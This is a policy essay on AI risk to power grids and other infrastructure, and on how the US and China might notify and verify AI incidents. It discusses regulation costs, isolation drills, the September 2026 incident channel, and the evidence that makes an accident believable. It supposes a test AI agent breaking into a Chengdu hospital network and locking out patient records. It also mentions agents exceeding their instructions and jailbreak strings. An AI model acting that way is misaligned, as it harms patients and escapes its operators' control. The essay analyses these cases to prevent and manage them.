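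Delegation has not generally failed, either. American airlines flew for almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash, while the FAA relied heavily on delegation. Good pilots, maintenance and air traffic control deserve much of the credit, but the record makes it hard to argue that manufacturers' employees should never check their own company's work. It better supports outside review of the few functions that could cause a catastrophe, and of any change to them.

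Airlines could also use other aircraft while the MAX was grounded. A regulator that finds a dangerous fault in an assistant that 50 utilities rely on can safely order them to switch it off only if they can operate without it.

### Cost, delay and false confidence

Requirements cost money whether or not they prevent failures. Power Magazine put the cost of managing compliance at $40,000 to $50,000 for a small company and up to hundreds of thousands for a large one. If those are yearly figures, 1,000 small companies at $50,000 and 300 large ones at $500,000 would spend $200 million a year. If the requirements cut blackouts on the scale of 2003 from one every 20 years to one every 40, they would save $100 million to $250 million a year. On these rough assumptions, the requirements would roughly break even, before counting smaller outages, new equipment or any risk of war.

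Regulators could save money by requiring less evidence for AI tools that can't do much harm. A tool that summarizes maintenance reports doesn't need as much evidence as a switching assistant. NERC took a similar approach in 2014, when it began to concentrate its monitoring on the companies that pose the most risk to the grid.

Delay can also do harm, because some AI would make the grid safer. If an assistant would prevent $50 million of damage a year, a one-year approval process costs $50 million. The process is still worthwhile if it has a 10% chance of catching a fault that would cause a $1 billion blackout, an expected saving of $100 million. If it took three years, it would cost $150 million and no longer be worthwhile. A utility can avoid some of the delay by having the assistant make recommendations that nobody follows and comparing them with what the operators did. Regulators should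 also consider old equipment, because a company may keep a worse system for longer if only new ones need evidence.

Companies may also produce paperwork without improving safety. In the first audits under the grid standards, companies learned that describing a procedure well in conversation did not count as documented evidence. Some managers handed the standards to junior engineers on top of their other duties, and at small companies one person often did the work part-time. These problems are a good reason to require fewer documents and more demonstrations. Logs are an exception because investigators will need them after a blackout.

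False confidence is harder to deal with, since it can cancel out a real improvement. If an assistant makes 100 unsafe recommendations a year and operators catch 90, 10 get through. If an approved version makes only 50, but operators trust the certificate and catch only 30, 20 get through, twice as many as before. David Hilt, a former NERC vice president who worked on the 2003 investigation, told Power Magazine that complacency was the greatest threat to reliability.

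The best response is to test the operator and the AI assistant together, and to keep testing them after approval. Airport scanners insert images of fake weapons among those of real bags to check that staff are still looking. A utility could insert bad recommendations in the same way, as long as a safeguard stopped any that the operator accepted before they reached the breakers.

Finally, rivals may not comply. Ontario had mandatory standards for more than a year before the 2003 blackout, according to CTV News' *Repeat of widespread blackout unlikely, firm says*, and the official report called Ontario a model for system operators. Ontario still lost power because it shared a grid with companies that had no such rules. China and the United States don't share a grid, so American requirements would still prevent American blackouts, but they wouldn't prevent a failure in China that Beijing blamed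 on Washington. If each country contributed half the risk, halving American failures would cut the total risk by a quarter.

The worry that requirements would let foreign rivals get ahead is weak for utilities, which don't compete with foreign utilities. It is stronger for AI developers. Their agents can also enter another country's systems from outside its jurisdiction, so higher penalties in that country would only raise costs for developers its law already covers.

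### Diversity, manual operation and isolation

Some measures, such as buying from different suppliers, would help even if nobody could make the AI more reliable. A faulty update reaches only one supplier's customers, so a sector with five suppliers would lose about a fifth of its systems. Diversity helps less when the same situation causes errors in all the models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which separate programmers wrote software to the same specification. Their programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Language models from different companies often share mistakes too, so a conventional guard is likely to be a better check on a model than a second model.

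Manual operation lets people keep infrastructure running when every model is wrong. It is too slow for the last minutes of a cascade, so it has to work alongside automatic relays. Staff also need to practice it. Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* notes that CISA wants operators to rehearse switching to manual operation in exercises and drills, not just write a plan. Drills take staff time every year, and a company that bought AI to cope with a staff shortage may have little to spare.

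The rehearsals are part of CI Fortify, which CISA launched on 5 May 2026. The programme asks operators to plan for a conflict in which their phone, internet and supplier connections are unreliable and an attacker already has some access to their operational technology. Operators should be able to disconnect vital systems and keep supplying their most important customers for weeks or months. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA modelled the programme on Australian advice, and the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) set the goal at three months. WaterISAC's *CISA Launches CI Fortify* (2026) describes the American version as encouragement, so operators can ignore it.

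In July, the American, Australian, British and Canadian cyber agencies published joint guidance on isolating control systems (HSToday's *CISA Releases Joint Guidance to Isolate Operational Technology and Enabling Systems*). The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which led the work, describes a fictional transmission company that disconnects its control systems in five stages. The company first blocks remote staff from reaching them, then blocks remote access from within its own sites. Next it cuts all links between office computers and the control systems, then the less important links to other companies' control systems, and finally it isolates its own control systems completely. The company decides in advance what would trigger each stage.

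CISA designed the programme for attacks, but it would also help with several of the AI scenarios. An outside agent can't enter a disconnected system. A utility that has practised operating in isolation can also keep running if it loses a foreign AI model overnight, and while preparing it will find out whether its assistant runs in a remote data centre. Isolation may also help with premise 3. If a blackout begins three days after the control systems were disconnected, a foreign hacker can't be directing it over the internet, though software planted earlier could still have caused it.

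Isolation does not stop faults inside the network, such as the FAA's router fault in November. It also does not remove an intruder who is already there, according to the head of the security company Xage, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. The joint guidance adds that isolated systems miss security fixes, that outsiders can see less of what happens in them, and that staff may carry in malware on USB sticks. Some companies cannot disconnect fully because their sites are too far apart or their service depends on the internet.

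Many utilities are probably far from the goal. JP Castellanos, who works for a security vendor, wrote in Power Magazine that most utilities overestimate how isolated they are, and that audits often find undisclosed connections. CISA has begun assessing a few operators, but its regional offices, which do much of this work, have lost many staff.

Disconnecting also forces a company into manual procedures and interrupts its data links with neighbouring utilities and dispatch operators. If a company tried this for the first time during a standoff, it could cause the accident it was trying to avoid. A rival that saw hundreds of American utilities disconnect on the same day might wonder whether Washington was preparing to strike. The joint guidance recommends regular isolation tests, including tests that disconnect every vital system at once, because testing systems one at a time can miss dependencies.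 If utilities held these tests in calm months, their staff would know what to expect, and foreign intelligence services would have seen utilities disconnect before.

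## Notification and verification between states

A utility may use a good safety case to persuade its engineers and a regulator that its AI controller is safe, but a rival government cannot question those engineers or search the logs. The utility has good reason not to publish the safety case, because its full list of hazards would show an attacker where the grid is weak. Even a rival that obtained it would know that a country planning an attack could have written the same document.

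Rivals care about each other's AI rules. Before the September talks between Washington and Beijing, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment said the Chinese side was concerned about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough, according to ThePrint. But good domestic rules can also make an accident harder to explain to a rival. If Washington had spent years telling Beijing that American agents almost never exceed their instructions, Beijing would be more likely to think an American agent in a Chinese utility was there on purpose.

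Diplomats use the term confidence-building measure for a step, such as notification or data exchange, by which states lower the chance of misunderstanding. For AI accidents, a state might need to do three separate things:

- Notification: tell the other state that an accident has happened.
- Proof of accident: give it evidence that nobody ordered the event.
- Compliance verification: let it check that both sides are keeping a rule they have agreed on.

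A stray Indian BrahMos cruise missile landed in Pakistan in 2022. India took two days to notify Pakistan and did not go beyond notification. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, which might have supplied some proof that the launch was accidental, but India ran its own. There was also no rule whose compliance could be verified, because the two countries' agreement to announce missile tests covers only ballistic missiles.

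### Shared tests and incident reports

In *Time to Act*, Wallin and Reddie (2023) propose that states, including rivals, agree on how to test AI systems and report incidents to one another. They are mainly concerned with military AI, but most of the proposal would also work for infrastructure.

Wallin and Reddie think governments could publish AI safety research while guarding their training data, as AI companies already do. Their proposal relies on a distinction between making an AI system perform well and checking that it behaves acceptably. If Chinese researchers found a reliable way to tell when a neural network is facing conditions unlike its training data, an American company could use the method on a medical scanner or a demand forecast without learning how China builds either. Wallin and Reddie suggest working through existing standards bodies, such as the joint AI committee of ISO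 and IEC.

The distinction is not always clear. Wallin and Reddie mention strings of apparent gibberish that make a language model ignore its safeguards. A method for finding such strings helps an attacker as much as it helps a defender test the model. States will probably share tests for ordinary errors more readily, which are the tests that matter for accidents.

One nuclear precedent, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, shows why a shared method matters. The treaty prohibited underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. Foreign seismologists could detect a test, but the strength of the tremor depends on the rock as well as the size of the explosion. By commonly used formulas, a magnitude of 6.1 corresponds to roughly 160 kilotons at the main Soviet test site and about 500 at the American one in Nevada. The treaty provided for an exchange of geological data, but it did not enter into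 force until 1990. Before then, the United States accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, partly because early American estimates assumed that Soviet rock was more like Nevada's than it was.

AI test results need similar background information. If a Chinese laboratory reports that a model gave safe answers 99.9% of the time, an American engineer has to know what the questions were, whether the model had seen them before, and who graded the answers.

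Wallin and Reddie point to the alert system run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a precedent for incident reports. The system has over 1,000 users in more than 150 countries. It supports a convention that states adopted five months after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which the Soviet Union acknowledged only after Swedish instruments detected the fallout. Reports of AI failures could reassure a neighbouring state and also alert it that its own systems have the same weakness. Governments would have a selfish reason to take part for the sake of these warnings, since a utility in Shanghai may run the same freely available model as one in Ohio. But if a government decided to hide an AI accident, other countries would have no equivalent instruments to detect it.

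### Rules for ships and for machines

In May 1967, an American destroyer, the USS *Walker*, collided with Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days. Five years later, the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It required their ships to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals, and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missiles at each other. Each side also had to announce dangerous activities at sea several days ahead, and officers met every year to discuss incidents.

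The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union needed no inspectors, because a captain could see and photograph another ship breaking the rules. It did not limit the number of ships or their weapons. Dangerous encounters became less common but did not stop. In 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea.

In their 2021 paper on AI and stability, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" on this model, mainly for uncrewed ships and aircraft. If a crewed ship suddenly turns towards another, the other captain can assume the turn was deliberate, but if the ship is uncrewed, a software fault could have caused it. An agreement could set out how such machines should behave near foreign forces and give both sides a place to discuss what went wrong.

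It would be harder to extend this to software agents. Ships fly flags and both crews see the same collision, while a network defender sees only commands arriving from a rented server. As a kind of flag, developers could attach a digitally signed label to all traffic that leaves their test networks, with a telephone number that somebody answers at night. The developer's own equipment would have to add the label, because an agent might drop it. Such a label might have let Hugging Face identify OpenAI's agents on the first weekend. But a spy would never use one, and the label would disappear once an agent began working from a machine it had broken into.

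The United States and China have held maritime safety talks since 1998. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing AI dialogue based partly on those talks. The two countries would use it to agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. Godek and Elmgren argue that such talks can last if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides gain something.

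The maritime talks are still active. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the two militaries met that November, the same week their presidents met. But China cancelled the talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Godek and Elmgren's model therefore failed in the kind of crisis where an AI accident would be most dangerous.

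### The channel agreed in September 2026

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. Later in 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington, as Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* recounts.

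In May 2026, after President Trump visited Beijing, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). At their Washington summit in September, the leaders added a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ slightly.

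| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | The countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The sides agreed on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | They agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | They agreed to establish a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

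The omissions in both texts matter more than the differences in wording. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other, and this was still unclear two months later. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

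Experts disagree about the threshold. Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorized access to computers in the other country, which would have covered an intrusion like either of the 2026 breaches. Kyle Chan expected the governments to focus on grave physical or economic harm, a standard that would have excluded both breaches. Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a post on research at the think tank IAPS, proposes counting an event only if it endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response.

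A high threshold limits the number of messages, but it excludes the shorter route to a crisis, which involves no outage. A low threshold might be manageable, since the earlier, very rough estimate of 500 incidents a year for one large company comes to about ten a week, and only some would involve the other country. The two sides could exchange a weekly list of harmless incidents and discuss the rest by phone. This would also give the staff regular practice outside emergencies, as Karson and Koh want.

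Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that both leaders should quickly learn of any incident affecting nuclear command systems or infrastructure of similar importance. Existing hotlines may not make that possible. According to Karson and Koh, China did not answer calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after a Chinese fighter and an American spy plane collided near Hainan in 2001. The defence ministries' telephone link requires 48 hours' notice for a call.

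Karson and Koh would therefore give the new channel to civilian agencies, which they expect to be less exposed to political disputes than military ones. For the United States, they suggest the State Department, with technical help from CAISI, the government's main point of contact with AI developers. For China, they suggest the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration. Technical staff working on the channel could at least ask sensible questions about a log.

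### What happened in November

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, which is similar to Wallin and Reddie's proposal.

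Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. China's account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The next day, Trump announced that the two would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details. Bessent told CNBC that both leaders agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this agreement in any written statement from the talks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only a broader remark by Xi that AI should remain under human control, according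 to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

The leaders' meeting took place, but it is unclear whether either government counts it as the AI dialogue's November exchange. As of early December, there seems to be no public report of a separate session or a working incident channel. The two militaries' talks on crisis communications have made more visible progress. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two sides agreed in September to sign a memorandum on the subject. A military working group on crisis communications then met in Washington on 2 and 3 November.

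### An agent in a hospital

Suppose an American company is testing a research agent, and on a Saturday night the agent breaks into the computer network of a hospital in Chengdu to look for treatment statistics. It changes a password that the hospital's software needs, so staff can no longer open patient records and ambulances have to go elsewhere. Investigators trace the commands to rented servers in the United States.

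Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an incident was not a deliberate attack. The first call does not have to settle that, because China mainly needs the agent to stop. A workable timetable might look like this:

| When | Who reports | To whom | What |
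|---|---|---|---|
| Within an hour of the failure | The hospital | Chinese authorities | What has failed and whether patients are in danger |
| As soon as the traffic points abroad | The Chinese desk | The American desk | Times, network addresses and whether the activity is continuing |
| Within the next hour | The American desk | AI developers and cloud companies | A request to search for those addresses |
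| Within an hour of a match | The company | The hospital and the American desk | That it has stopped the agent, and every machine and password the agent touched |
| Immediately afterwards | The American desk | The Chinese desk | Whose agent it was and what nobody knows yet |
| Within a few days | The company | Investigators in both countries | The agent's task and its full log |

Existing rules provide only parts of this. China's one-hour deadline would apply if the hospital counts as critical information infrastructure and the failure as a relatively serious incident. Under the American practices of October 2026, which are voluntary, the company should tell the hospital, NIST and the NSA. California's law would require a report to the state government if the loss of control injured or killed a patient. No public rule appears to require Washington to pass any of this information to Beijing.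 The NSA would also be a poor choice to contact Beijing, because part of its job is spying on China.

If three of five developers have searched their logs and found nothing, the American desk should report exactly that in its first reply. A flat denial could later turn out to be wrong.

Several records could make the company's account credible:

- The agent's log should match the hospital's own. The hospital could keep back a few details, such as the times of three failed logins, and check whether the company's log contains them.
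- The company could have deposited a digital fingerprint of its logs with an outside body every hour. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. This would show that nobody rewrote the log after the call.
- Investigators could give the same model everything the agent had seen up to the moment before the break-in, and run it 100 times on a copy of the network. If it broke in again 40 times, an accident would be much easier to believe. Restarting the whole task would be less useful, because very rare behaviour might not recur in thousands of runs.
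- The company could list every entry point the agent had used. A spy would be reluctant to do this, because the hospital would close them all.

None of this rules out a secret order. An intelligence agency could have written an innocent task for the agent in advance and then steered it by other means. But the evidence could still make a deliberate attack unlikely. Suppose a company would give a complete list of entry points after nine accidents in ten, but a spy agency would do so after only one operation in 20. If the probability of a deliberate attack was 25% at the start of a crisis (odds of 1:3), a complete list would lower it to about 2% (1:54). The hospital would have to check that the list was complete, since a spy agency could leave out the entry point it valued most.

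### Late reports and false ones

A working notification channel can make silence look like a sign of an attack. Suppose Beijing believes that Washington reports nine in ten American accidents within a day, and that an attacker would report nothing. If a day passes without a notice, the odds that an incident was an attack rather than an accident rise from 1:3 to 10:3, and Beijing should put the probability of an attack at about 77%. If Washington in fact reports only three in ten accidents that quickly, the probability should be about 32%, and Beijing would have overestimated it by reasoning correctly from a false belief about American reporting.

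That mistake is plausible, since OpenAI took 53 days to notice the Medicare breach. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. Karson and Koh agree that domestic reporting is underdeveloped but think waiting for it to mature could take too long. Their case for starting now is convincing as long as each government tells the other how often its own companies miss incidents, which few governments will want to admit to a rival.

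Secrecy is another obstacle because a notice may reveal what a company was testing and which weakness its agent exploited, while the victim's reply reveals what its defenders can detect. Triolo thought the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. Karson and Koh would limit the channel to technical facts, exclude disputes over who was responsible, and redirect clearly hostile incidents that have been attributed to a state. These limits might keep the channel open, but a victim that wrongly believes a state attacked it could decide not to use the channel when a call would help most.

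A state could also call a spying operation an accident. A false claim may work once, but it is harder to repeat if both sides keep a record. Suppose 2% of the outside sites that a country's AI agents use in their work belong to infrastructure companies. If the agents are no more likely to misbehave on those sites than on others, about one of 40 genuine accidents should involve such a company. If 15 of the country's 40 notices do, the other side should stop believing them. This is another advantage of a low notification threshold, since a record containing only disasters would be too short to show a pattern.

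Mistrust is mutual. A paper from Tsinghua University's security institute warns that AI-enabled cyber incidents "could easily be misinterpreted as intentional escalation" between major powers (Tsinghua CISS). Chinese experts would therefore need no persuading that the problem exists, but their government might still doubt a particular American explanation.

### Rules that outsiders cannot check

Verifying compliance is much harder for AI than for missiles. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, and the New START treaty let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. But a missile looks the same in flight whether an officer or a program chose to launch it. Even inspectors who examined the launch software could not be sure that nobody would replace it after they left.

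Bessent's rule about major military operations has this problem. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would also have to decide which operations are major and how much a person must do, since an officer who approves a machine's recommendations every two seconds is involved but has little control.

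A comparable civilian rule would require developers to test their agents only behind secure filters. Inspectors could examine the filters at one laboratory and still miss a second laboratory they did not know about. Overhead images can show large data centres, but not which model is running inside or what instructions it has.

States can agree to notify each other of incidents before they have a way to verify compliance. In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, though neither could inspect the other to check that it kept the promise. Notification can also continue after inspections end. Wallin and Reddie point out that when New START collapsed in 2023, Russia pledged to keep announcing missile launches under a 1988 agreement.

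Launch notices are useful because the recipient can compare them with its own radar. The radar shows that a missile is flying, and the notice gives the reason. Similarly, when an AI agent is in a foreign network, the victim has its own logs and mainly needs to know the intent. Notification should therefore help most with the shorter route.

Notification between states would be of limited help in a blackout. If an American AI model dispatching power cut off half the country, China would have no accident to report. It could only deny responsibility, as it would if it had caused the blackout. It would be more useful for Washington to tell Beijing that engineers had found no sign of an attack so far and that any movement of American forces was a precaution. That could keep China from preparing for a retaliation that nobody had ordered, but it would not help the Americans identify the cause of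 the blackout.
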